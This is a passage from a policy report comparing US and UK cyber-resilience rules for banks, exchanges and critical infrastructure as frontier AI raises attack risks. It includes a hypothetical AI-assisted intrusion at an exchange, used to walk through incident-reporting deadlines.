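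Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told a workshop for community banks on 29 September that boards and managers should be active in preventing cyber incidents, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026). She also said that oversight should depend on a bank's size and complexity.

The three agencies do not appear to have issued a joint statement to banks on frontier AI like the one the UK authorities published on 15 May. They could have done so without writing a new rule. In January 2020 the OCC and the FDIC issued a *Joint Statement on Heightened Cybersecurity Risk*, which restated sound practice.

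### The model risk guidance and what it leaves out

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, how much capital to hold and which payments look fraudulent. Model risk is the danger of losses or bad decisions because a model is wrong or used for the wrong purpose. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance (SR 26-2 at the Fed and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC) excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC (2026) says the guidance sets no enforceable standards and generally excludes models at community banks.

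The guidance does not exempt banks from federal supervision over cyberattacks that use frontier AI, because it concerns the models a bank uses, not those an attacker uses. If a criminal uses an AI agent to corrupt a ledger, the information security standards and the 36-hour rule apply just as they would if the criminal had typed every command by hand.

The exclusion matters more when a bank uses a frontier model in its own defence. Under the 2011 guidance, banks validated a model by examining its design and testing its results, mostly before they used it. This works reasonably well for a credit model, which applies a documented method to a fixed set of inputs, but badly for a model that its developer updates every few weeks and that may give two different answers to the same question. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*,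 argues that full validation of such tools is "nearly impossible" and that a bank that waits for it will face attackers who use the tools without waiting.

Although the guidance excludes these models, the agencies wrote that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls on tools outside the guidance. If a bank gives an AI agent permission to shut down servers and the agent stops payments by mistake, the bank cannot use the exclusion to excuse its weak controls.

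The bank still has to decide which controls are adequate. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves. In its May report, the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the law firm Goodwin took this as a sign that formal guidance was coming.

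The OCC has since partly addressed the complaint. In autumn 2026 it published a framework that helps examiners judge how banks use "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems and includes components on operational resilience and cybersecurity (OCC, 2026).

Its main principle is that controls should become stronger as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology, so a basic agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. When using AI for defence, the invented bank could likewise let a frontier model search a copy of its code with light supervision, but it would need much tighter limits on a simple script that can disconnect the payments platform. The framework is written for examiners and addresses banks' own use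 of AI, so it does not cover how quickly a bank should patch when attackers use AI.

### The third-party guidance proposal

On 11 September the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed replacing the 2023 guidance on suppliers. They later extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance remains in place until they finish replacing it.

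The agencies want banks to spend less time on paperwork and more on the suppliers that could do serious damage. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) compares the proposed guidance with the existing version. Under the proposal, examiners would consider a bank's "reasonable judgment" about its risks, and departing from the guidance would not by itself justify supervisory action. Banks could share the work of assessing suppliers through a consortium, which would suit small banks that use the same few suppliers. A bank would remain liable for what its suppliers do when they perform regulated banking activities.

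The proposal's most important change for resilience is the removal of "critical activities". Under the 2023 guidance, banks should oversee a supplier more closely if its failure could significantly affect customers. The proposal instead defines a higher-risk relationship as one whose disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of law or material harm to the bank's financial condition.

Suppose a payment software company fails for two days, costing a large bank $200,000 in lost fees and extra staffing and leaving 300,000 customers unable to pay their bills. Under the 2023 guidance, the supplier would be critical because of the effect on customers. Under the proposal, the bank could treat it as an ordinary supplier because the loss is trivial for a large bank, unless the delay also broke a law, such as the rules on how soon banks must release deposited money. A UK bank would have to plan for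 the same failure because of the harm to customers. The agencies could close this gap in the final text by adding serious harm to customers to the definition.

The proposal would also let banks decide not to keep extensive inventories of low-risk suppliers, such as those that provide office support. However, a supplier's connection to the bank's network is a better guide to cyber risk than the type of service it provides. In 2013, attackers got into the American retailer Target with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and an AI agent can try hundreds of such routes cheaply. A bank that shortens its inventory should therefore keep every supplier that has a login to its systems.

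Most small banks depend heavily on a core provider, the company that runs their account records and basic banking software. On the day the agencies proposed their third-party risk management guidance, they also issued a statement on how community banks deal with these companies (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). A core provider that serves hundreds of banks is an attractive target for attackers, and one small bank has little power to make it patch its software faster.

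### Supervisors as a target

Bank supervisors hold information that an attacker would value highly. To judge whether a bank is safe, examiners may need to see its network plans, penetration test results and list of unfixed vulnerabilities. An attacker with the invented bank's list of 1,280 open flaws could give it to an AI agent and skip most of the search for weaknesses. Breaking into a supervisor's systems might give an attacker such lists for many banks at once.

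Supervisors have already lost sensitive information in this way. In April 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had accessed the emails of its executives and staff, which included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition.

On 16 July 2026 the three agencies issued a joint statement on how they will handle banks' most sensitive information. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), examiners may, for example, review such material at the bank instead of copying it onto agency systems. The agencies also promised to notify affected banks of any potential or confirmed material breach involving confidential supervisory information, as soon as practicable and within 72 hours of discovery, unless the law prevents it.

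On-site review is the more valuable of the two measures because an attacker cannot steal from the OCC a document that the OCC never held. It does not protect material the agencies collected in earlier years, and examiners will probably still take away notes and conclusions that reveal a lot.

The agencies' promise to notify banks within 72 hours is weaker than the duty they impose on banks. A codified rule requires banks to report within 36 hours, whereas nobody can enforce the agencies' promise, as Pape pointed out in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (2026). An attacker with one of the newest models and a stolen vulnerability list could also be inside a bank well before the notice arrived. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over the undefended Zero Energy network in less than a day.

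The period starts when an agency discovers the breach, so its ability to detect intruders matters as much as the deadline. The OCC's inspector general rated the OCC's security programme at maturity level 4 for 2025, but the Federal Reserve Board's fell from level 4 to level 3 that year, a rating that counts as "not effective" under the federal framework. eWeek reported that only 48 of the Board's 88 full-time cybersecurity staff answered to its chief information officer. The Board says that the remaining weaknesses are mainly in governance and that it is reorganising.

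In September 2026 the Fed's inspector general also reported weaknesses in how information security incidents are identified and resolved (Volkova, 2026, *Fed watchdog flags gaps in security incident oversight*). If those weaknesses affect breaches of the Fed's own systems, banks may not learn of a breach until much more than 72 hours after an intruder gets in.

### Whether flexible guidance is enough

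The best argument for the federal approach is that the necessary duties already exist and fixed instructions would soon be outdated. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners can use their existing tools without new rules on AI. Banks also differ widely. Of the 961 banks that the OCC supervised in September 2025, 695 had less than $1 billion in assets. A three-day limit for fixing severe flaws might be too slow for a global bank's payment system and impossible for a rural bank to meet if it has to wait for its core provider.

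Critics reply that without specific guidance, banks have to guess what regulators expect. The OCC recommends "timely" patching without saying what that means for a severe flaw. Without a common text, its about 2,000 examiners could reach different conclusions about similar banks. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general also want a firmer approach to AI, and contrasts their appeal to Congress with the federal agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance.

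The case for flexibility justifies avoiding a fixed patching deadline, but it does not justify giving banks so little guidance. The UK's joint statement gave every British bank the same short list of things to improve without setting a deadline. New York did something similar a week later, but its letters did not apply to banks without a New York licence. The federal agencies may worry that a joint statement would turn into a checklist, which is the habit they are trying to break with the third-party proposal. They could reduce that risk by describing the results they want, such as a tested ability to rebuild from clean backups, and leaving the method to each bank.

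Published documents may understate what supervisors are doing, because most of their conversations with banks are confidential. A global bank with examiners on site all year probably knows their views on frontier AI. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter who said in October that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

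Small banks hear from examiners less often. The OCC fully examines each bank every 12 to 18 months, though it can visit sooner. A small bank last examined in March 2026, before Anthropic unveiled Mythos, might not have another full examination until September 2027. The ICBA (2026), the small banks' trade association, was in contact by April with members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's initiative with large companies to secure critical software. That may get flaws fixed in the software small banks buy, but the banks will not learn from it what their examiners will expect.

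## US rules for exchanges, clearing houses and brokers

Unlike the federal bank agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a binding resilience rule for some of the firms it regulates. Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI) requires stock exchanges, clearing agencies and some other trading systems to keep their technology working and to report failures and intrusions to the SEC. The regulation is the closest US counterpart to the UK's operational resilience rules. It does not cover brokers, which have narrower duties, mostly about customer data. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has separate rules for futures and swaps markets.

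| Rule | Who it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation SCI | Exchanges, clearing agencies, larger share-trading systems | In force; the SEC withdrew a proposed expansion in June 2025 |
| Regulation S-P, as amended in 2024 | Brokers, investment advisers, funds, transfer agents | In force for firms of every size since June 2026 |
| Public-company incident disclosure | Listed companies | Apparently unchanged, though bank groups want it cancelled |
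| CFTC system safeguards | Futures exchanges, swap trading platforms, derivatives clearing houses, swap data repositories | In force |

### Which markets Regulation SCI covers

The SEC adopted Regulation SCI in 2014 to replace its 1989 and 1991 policy statements, which exchanges had followed voluntarily. The rule (eCFR, *Regulation SCI*, 2014) binds, among others, national securities exchanges such as Nasdaq, registered clearing agencies, the companies that combine prices from every exchange into one public feed, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers.

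The rule also covers larger alternative trading systems, which are private venues that brokers usually run. A system can qualify by handling at least 1% of the average daily dollar volume in exchange-listed stocks during four of the previous six months. The thresholds are based only on share trading, so the rule doesn't cover a platform for government or corporate bonds, whatever its size.

WatersTechnology's *Reg SCI expansion set to increase broker-dealer systems scrutiny, reporting* described an early plan to widen Regulation SCI. In March 2023 the SEC formally proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but in June 2025 it withdrew that proposal and a separate one on brokers' cybersecurity. Some brokers execute more share orders than some exchanges do but do not have to meet Regulation SCI's standards. FINRA oversees roughly 3,184 brokerage firms, according to Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s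 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*. FINRA requires these firms to have business continuity plans but sets no recovery time.

### What an exchange has to do

Regulation SCI applies to systems that directly support trading, clearing and settlement, order routing, market data, market regulation or surveillance. Its security standards also apply to "indirect" systems, meaning those whose breach would be reasonably likely to threaten the main ones. The set of indirect systems can grow as attackers improve, because an AI agent can follow routes that a human intruder would give up on. An exchange that listed its indirect systems in 2024 should therefore check the list again. The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal 2026 include how exchanges classify their vendors' systems, according to Mondaq's *SEC Division of Examinations Announces 2026 Exam Priorities*.

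The central duty is to have, maintain and enforce written policies "reasonably designed" to give systems adequate capacity, integrity, resiliency, availability and security. An exchange has to estimate its future capacity needs and run stress tests to check whether it could still process trades accurately during a surge in orders. It also has to look for vulnerabilities, monitor its systems for problems and keep backups in more than one region.

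The policies must also provide for testing any change to a main system before it goes live, so an exchange has less freedom than a bank to install an urgent patch untested. It has to test faster or isolate the affected machines while it tests.

An exchange must run a penetration test at least once every three years, whereas New York requires its covered entities to run one every year. An exchange that last tested in January 2026, before Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, could therefore wait until January 2029. It would still find that wait hard to defend, because it must also carry out regular reviews for external threats, review its whole compliance every year and promptly fix any deficiencies in its policies. The results of the yearly review go to its board and the SEC.

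Regulation SCI gives exchanges a protection that New York's covered entities lack. It treats an exchange's policies as reasonably designed if they are consistent with current industry standards from a US government body or a widely recognised organisation. This gives exchanges certainty, but standards take years to write, so an exchange's policies could count as reasonable under a standard that predates autonomous attacks. The protection doesn't help an exchange that fails to follow its own policies, and the SEC could argue that an old standard is no longer "current".

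An exchange must also choose the members it would need to keep the market orderly during a disaster, and require them to join tests of its backup plans at least once a year. It must coordinate these tests with other exchanges and clearing agencies. Participation in the Bank of England's stress test, by contrast, is voluntary.

### Recovery times compared with UK impact tolerances

An exchange's recovery plans must aim to restore "critical" systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption and resume trading by the next business day. Critical systems include those for clearing and settlement, trading halts, and opening and closing the market where a stock has its main listing. In the UK, each firm sets its own impact tolerance based on the harm an outage would cause. The US approach prevents an exchange from setting itself a lenient target, but two hours may be too long for some services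 and shorter than necessary for others.

The American duty is also weaker in two ways. A UK firm must be able to stay within its tolerance in any severe but plausible disruption, whereas a US exchange needs plans "reasonably designed" to meet its targets. Those targets apply only after a "wide-scale disruption", which the rule does not define. Regulators took the phrase from planning after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they had in mind regional losses of power, transport or telecommunications. A cyberattack on one exchange might not qualify, even if it stops trading nationwide. A backup in another region is also poor protection against an intruder who corrupts data, because the exchange may copy the corrupted data to the backup within seconds.

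### Customer data and public disclosure

Amended Regulation S-P requires brokers and other covered firms to have a written incident response programme and to tell customers about unauthorised access to their information (Orrick, *SEC announces examination priorities for fiscal year 2026*, 2025). Larger firms had to comply from 3 December 2025 and smaller ones from June 2026. A firm must notify affected customers as soon as practicable, and within 30 days of becoming aware of the breach, unless it investigates and finds that substantial harm is unlikely. It must also ensure that its suppliers report breaches to it within 72 hours.

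These duties, like the banks' information security standards, do not limit downtime. A broker whose trading app fails for two days without exposing customer data does not have to notify anyone under Regulation S-P.

A 2023 SEC rule requires listed companies to describe their cyber risk management every year and to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* found that companies were debating how much to include about AI in their reports for 2025. The SEC declined to comment on what it was looking for.

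Banks oppose the SEC's 2023 cyber disclosure rule. In April 2026, five trade groups told the SEC that their members already face extensive incident-reporting duties (SIFMA, *Reforming Regulation S-K’s Cybersecurity Disclosures (Joint Trades)*, 2026). In June, one of the five, the Bank Policy Institute, asked the SEC to cancel the rule, arguing that frontier models expose companies to unprecedented threats (Roland, *US SEC should cancel 2023 cyber disclosure rules, banking group says*, 2026).

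The banks' concern about timing is fair because attackers can also read public filings. If a company discloses an attack before it has fixed the vulnerability, a second attacker with a capable AI model could find the same vulnerability within hours. Criminals have also used the SEC's disclosure rule to threaten victims, and in 2023 a ransomware gang reported a victim to the SEC for failing to disclose. But a company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response, and the US attorney general can allow a delay for national security or public safety. Confidential reports to regulators also do not inform investors, who may be buying shares in a company that cannot currently serve its customers. The banks' arguments support a longer delay in some cases more than they support repealing the rule.

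The SEC's spring 2026 agenda was mostly deregulatory, according to a Sidley memorandum on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026), so the banks may yet succeed. As of early December, the SEC does not appear to have repealed the rule, and companies still have to plan for the four-day deadline.

### The CFTC's system safeguards

The CFTC requires derivatives clearing houses, futures exchanges and swap trading platforms to analyse their technology risks, plan for recovery and test their defences. Its testing rules are stricter than Regulation SCI's. Clearing houses and the largest futures exchanges must scan for vulnerabilities at least every three months and run penetration tests at least once a year. Systemically important clearing houses must plan to recover within two hours, and most others by the next business day.

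A futures exchange must promptly tell the CFTC about a cyber incident or targeted threat that actually or potentially jeopardises its systems. The word "potentially" extends the rule to some near misses, which most of the bank rules leave out. If an AI agent gets close to the trading system before staff stop it, the exchange should report it.

The rules cover suppliers less well. According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Commissioner Warns of Agentic AI Risks*, Kristin Johnson, then a CFTC commissioner, backed an advisory committee's proposal to build on the existing Rule 39.18 by requiring clearing houses to have comprehensive third-party risk programmes. The CFTC does not appear to have adopted that proposal or the broader resilience framework it proposed for futures brokers and swap dealers in December 2023.

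### What the SEC and CFTC have said about frontier AI

Neither agency appears to have published anything in 2026 as specific as New York's May letters. The SEC came closest on 23 October, when it released its examination priorities for the fiscal year that began on 1 October. In its announcement, the SEC (2026) listed operational resiliency, cybersecurity and "super intelligence" among its areas of focus for more than 34,000 registered firms. The priorities create no duties, but they indicate what examiners are likely to ask about.

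Almazora reports that SEC examiners will look at how firms defend against AI-powered cyberattacks. According to *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026), they will test whether firms are ready for AI-generated phishing and for deepfake voices and videos, such as a fake voicemail from a chief executive requesting an urgent transfer. In the previous year's priorities, the SEC was more concerned with whether firms described their own use of AI accurately. The change is welcome, but deception was already New York's main concern in October 2024. Training staff to check suspicious calls does little to stop an AI agent that finds a software flaw and has no contact with staff.

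The CFTC has concentrated on how markets use AI. In October its chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach to agentic finance and asked for the industry's views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. In December 2024, CFTC staff issued an advisory on regulated firms' use of AI, in which they reminded firms of their existing duties.

A CFTC advisory on round-the-clock trading may matter more for resilience. On 29 May 2026, CFTC staff reminded exchanges, clearing houses and futures brokers of their existing obligations if they move to such trading, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Staff Issues Advisory On 24/7 Trading, Clearing, And Settlement* (2026). An exchange that never closes has to install patches and rehearse a rebuild while customers trade, rather than over a weekend, and faster attacks give it less time to patch. Lyudvig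 (2026) reported in *DERIVSOURCE* that speakers at a futures industry webinar in September also warned about this combination of faster attacks and continuous trading.

### An AI-assisted intrusion at an exchange

Because there is so little guidance, an exchange has to work from the rules themselves. In one hypothetical case, a listed company owns a stock exchange and a futures exchange that share a maintenance network. At 2 a.m. on Monday 5 April 2027, an attacker uses a contractor's stolen password to let an AI agent into that network.

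Under Regulation SCI, a stock exchange's duty to tell the SEC about an incident begins when the senior manager responsible for the system, or that manager's designee, has a reasonable basis to conclude that an incident has occurred. If monitoring software flags several hundred failed logins overnight and an analyst suspects an intruder, the exchange does not yet have to tell the SEC. But it must have procedures for quickly telling the responsible manager or designee about *potential* incidents, so the analyst should report the suspicion without waiting for proof.

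By 4 a.m. the analyst has confirmed that the contractor's staff were not logged in, and the manager concludes that somebody has broken in. The maintenance network is an indirect system, and any unauthorised entry to it counts as an intrusion, even if the agent has changed nothing. The exchange must notify the SEC immediately, which it can do by telephone, and send written notice within 24 hours.

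An exception applies if the exchange reasonably estimates that an intrusion will have no impact or a trivial one. The exchange can then keep a record and include the intrusion in a quarterly report, in this case by 30 July. Making that estimate at 4 a.m. is risky, because an AI agent can reach many systems in two hours and the exchange does not yet know which ones it has reached. The SEC has penalised Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, over late notice of an intrusion.

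At 11 a.m. the agent disables the system that matches buyers with sellers, and trading stops. The exchange now has a second incident to report. It can delay telling members about the intrusion if disclosure would probably compromise its security or the investigation, provided it records its reasons. The rule has no such exception for outages, and this one significantly affects the market, so the exchange must promptly tell all its members which systems have failed.

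The exchange resumes trading at 9:30 a.m. on Tuesday, in time for the next-business-day target. If the attack also disabled the systems for reopening trading in its listed stocks, the exchange has missed the two-hour target by more than 20 hours. It could argue that that target does not apply because the attack was not a wide-scale disruption.

| Due | Notice | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 April, 4 a.m. | Intrusion at the stock exchange, immediately | SEC |
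| Monday, promptly after 4 a.m. | Threat to the futures exchange's systems | CFTC |
| Monday, promptly after 4 a.m. | Summary of the intrusion, unless the exchange has reason to delay | Members |
| Monday, 11 a.m. | Outage, immediately to the SEC and promptly to members | SEC and all members |
| Tuesday 6 April, 4 a.m. | Written notice of the intrusion | SEC |
| Tuesday 6 April, 11 a.m. | Written notice of the outage | SEC |
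| Tuesday 13 April | Public filing, if the parent decides on 7 April that the attack is material | Investors |
| Wednesday 5 May | Interim report, because the investigation is still open after 30 days | SEC |
| Friday 7 May | Breach notice, if a member broker learns on 7 April that the agent also copied its customers' data | The broker's customers |
| Friday 21 May | Final report, if the investigation closes on 14 May | SEC |

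The company could owe seven notices in the first 31 hours, while its engineers are trying to remove the agent and restore trading, so it needs people outside the technical team who can write the notices, and templates they have practised using. The first written notice to the SEC only has to be a good-faith best effort, so the exchange can send it before it knows how the agent got in or whether AI was involved. The final report must estimate members' and other parties' losses, which will take much longer to work out.

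At 4 a.m. the exchange faces its hardest decision, which is whether to warn its members. A warning could alert the attacker, who may then cause damage sooner. But if the exchange says nothing until trading stops, brokers stay connected to it for seven hours while an intruder is in its network. The exchange could reduce the risk to brokers by cutting the connections the agent is most likely to use and keeping the reason confidential.

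## Critical services outside finance in the UK and the US

A bank that can rebuild its own systems within hours still cannot serve customers without electricity or a working data centre. Governments regulate the resilience of such services separately from finance, through two kinds of duty. A resilience duty requires an operator to prepare for attacks, for example by patching its systems and keeping backups. A reporting duty requires it to tell the government about an attack, usually after the harm has begun. Reports help officials warn other potential targets, but a water company that meets its reporting duty may still be unable to run its pumps after an attack.

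| Law or standard | Reporting duty | Resilience duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | Significant disruption, within 72 hours | "Appropriate and proportionate" security measures | In force |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | First report in 24 hours, fuller one in 72 | Extends the 2018 duty to more companies | Still a bill |
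| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act 2022 | Incidents in 72 hours, ransom payments in 24 | None | Duties not yet in force |
| NERC CIP standards for the North American grid | Serious incidents within an hour | Patching, access control and recovery plans | In force |

### Where the UK bill stands

The 2018 regulations cover energy, transport, health, drinking water, digital infrastructure, and some digital services such as cloud computing. Twelve regulators enforce them, each in its own sector. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update them, but it has not yet become law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November 2026, and the Lords will return to it on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

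Royal assent will change little at first. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, updated in June, says that ministers' power to amend the regime starts on the day of assent. Most other provisions, including the new incident reports and the rules for data centres, will take effect only after a consultation and secondary legislation. Compliance Hub Wiki (2026) expects the main duties to take effect around 2028.

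Until then, the 2018 duties apply to operators. Like the broadly worded duties on banks, they become more demanding as attackers improve. The regulations set no deadline for patching and no maximum outage. Most of the regulators assess operators against the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, which describes the results an operator should achieve and lets it choose the method.

### Whom the bill would add

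In June 2024 criminals attacked a company that analysed blood tests for London hospitals. The NHS postponed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, and the attack contributed to a patient's death. The 2018 regulations applied to the hospitals but not to the supplier. Under the bill, regulators could designate such a company as a critical supplier, in a scheme that the government compares to the critical third parties regime in finance. Later regulations would set the suppliers' detailed security duties, so designation might at first do more to inform regulators about a supplier than to improve its security.

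The bill would also cover medium and large managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT, for instance by staffing a helpdesk or watching a network for intruders. An attacker who breaks into one may get administrator access to all its customers' systems. The Information Commission would regulate these companies. The bill applies to companies that provide relevant services in the UK wherever they are established, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, so it could cover a helpdesk in India that resets passwords for a hospital in Leeds.

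The bill would make data centres an essential service overseen by Ofcom, the communications regulator. As introduced, it covered those with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. It would also cover large load controllers, companies that manage when electric cars and other smart appliances draw power. An attacker who took over a load controller could switch on hundreds of thousands of appliances at once and unbalance the grid without attacking a power station.

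The bill would leave out many valuable targets. It does not cover car factories, although the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). It also excludes food producers and supermarkets, though ministers could later add sectors without a new act.

Most software makers would also have no duties under the bill, even though operators have to patch the flaws in their products. In the October budget, the government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for breaches that insecure products cause. Liability might do more than faster patching to reduce the number of flaws, but it would take years to affect the software already running in hospitals and pumping stations.

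The government estimates that the bill would cost less than £150 million a year, while cyberattacks cost UK businesses £14.7 billion a year. The bill would therefore pay for itself if it prevented about 1% of those losses. That is a small share, although many of the losses fall on businesses that the bill would not regulate.

### Reports, directions and penalties

Under the current regulations, an operator has to report an incident only if it significantly disrupts the service. A hospital that finds criminals inside its network before they lock any files may not have to report it. The bill would require organisations to report more incidents that could do serious harm. They would have to send a first notice to the regulator and the NCSC at the same time, within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, and a fuller report to both, again at the same time, within 72 hours.

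Peers disagreed about how broadly to define an incident. The amendment papers for UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* include a proposal to limit the definition to events "likely to have an adverse effect". The broader wording covers any event capable of having one. If AI agents probe every water company in the country each night, almost any successful login could meet the broader definition, and regulators might receive thousands of reports they have no time to read. But the narrower wording would make staff decide on the first day, when they know least, whether an intruder is likely to cause harm. The broader definition is probably the better choice if regulators publish clear thresholds for reporting.

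The bill would also let ministers order regulators or regulated organisations to act against imminent threats to national security. For example, a minister might order every electricity company to disconnect a remote-access product that attackers had begun to exploit. In August the government proposed letting ministers order essential services to stop using technology from companies that pose a national security risk, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026). The power to issue such orders is the part of the bill best suited to a fast attack, because an order could take effect in hours. But this power also requires secondary legislation, so ministers would not have it on the day the bill becomes law.

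The 2018 regulations cap fines at £17 million, whatever the size of the company. As introduced, the bill raised the maximum for the most serious breaches to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and set a maximum of £10 million or 2% for lesser ones. A company that ignored a ministerial direction could be fined up to 10% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of £5 billion, the maximum would be £200 million for the most serious breaches and £500 million for ignoring a direction, compared with £17 million now.

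### How the bill would reach banks

The bill would affect banks mainly through their suppliers. The data centres it covers hold financial systems, and managed service providers have "deep access into their customers' systems", as the government told peers in a debate recorded by Westminster Brief. A large cloud company could answer to the Information Commission under the bill and to the Bank of England as a critical third party, and might have to report the same failure to both. The bill does not add banks themselves as a regulated sector, although a bank with a very large data centre of its own might meet the 10-megawatt threshold.

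Small firms may gain the most from the bill. A financial adviser with ten staff has no duties under the FCA's operational resilience chapter and usually hires another company to run its IT. If that company is large enough, the bill would make it take proper security measures, which the adviser lacks the bargaining power to demand. *What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill means in practice* (Perez, 2026) urges such firms to start assessing the legislation before it arrives.

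Under the bill, a provider would have to identify and tell the customers it has probably harmed only after submitting its full report, according to Business Quarter, so banks should not rely on the bill for early warning. Suppose an attacker enters the invented bank's network through its managed service provider, and payments stop at 9 a.m. on Monday. If the provider becomes aware of the attack at the same moment, its full report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday, and it would not have to start contacting customers until then. The bank restored payments at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, 40 hours before that deadline. A bank therefore still needs a contract that obliges its provider to phone within an hour or two of finding an intruder.

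The notices would also be easy to fake. Real warnings may ask customers to change passwords or check their accounts, as fraudulent ones do. In a survey of 1,000 UK adults for Exclaimer, a company that sells email services, 46% had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. An attacker inside a provider could use an AI model to write to hundreds of customers in the provider's usual style, with a link to a false login page in each notice. The bank and the provider should agree beforehand on a telephone number or other separate channel for checking notices.

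### The bill and frontier AI

*UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reports that members of the Lords complained in a July debate that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it". The complaint is weak when applied to attackers' tools, because a duty to protect a hospital's network applies whether a person or an AI agent attacks it, just as a bank's impact tolerance does. It is stronger when applied to AI developers, who may hold the best evidence of how an attack worked and have no obvious place in the bill. One amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) was meant to establish whether AI models count as a digital service.

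Some earlier proposals concerned AI that fails without an attacker. In February the Conservative MP Ben Spencer moved an amendment, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), to make incident reports state whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way the sector had not seen before. Operators would know this more often than whether an intruder had used AI, because the failed system would be their own. According to MLex, another proposal would have required regulated AI services to prove that they could neither carry out nor support attacks on critical infrastructure. No developer of a frontier model could prove that, because a model that can find flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

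In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement of 12 October, the UK AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, the use of frontier AI in the government's own defences, and another look at how the bill could protect essential services. A week later the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

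How much power the clause would give is disputed. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, with very broad discretion. The official purpose is narrower, but the two accounts are compatible, because anyone investigating how a model helped someone break into a power company would need the developer's records of that person's requests, and most of the leading developers are American. Later regulations would decide how far ministers could go, and enforcing them against a company with no British office would be difficult.

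### The US reporting act

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, after attacks such as the one that shut the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021. It replaces a mostly voluntary system with compulsory reports to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). An organisation would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of when it reasonably believes the incident occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

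None of this binds anyone until CISA finishes its rule. The agency missed its statutory deadline and then aimed for September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October. The review was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

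According to Paubox, the deadlines are settled but the scope is still open. The act covers the US government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water, health, transport and finance. CISA's 2024 draft would have applied to any organisation in those sectors above the government's small-business size limits, plus some smaller ones with important roles, such as water systems serving more than 3,300 people. CISA estimated that this would cover about 316,000 organisations. A narrower final rule would spare small utilities the paperwork, but attacks on them would go unreported, and a utility with two IT staff is an easy first target for someone trying out an AI agent.

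Enforcement under CIRCIA would be milder than under the UK bill. If an organisation does not report, CISA can ask it for information, then issue a subpoena, and finally have the Justice Department take it to court. The act sets no fine for a late report. It also bars agencies from taking enforcement action against a victim based on information they obtained only through a report. This protection encourages honest reporting, but the act does not require organisations to patch their systems.

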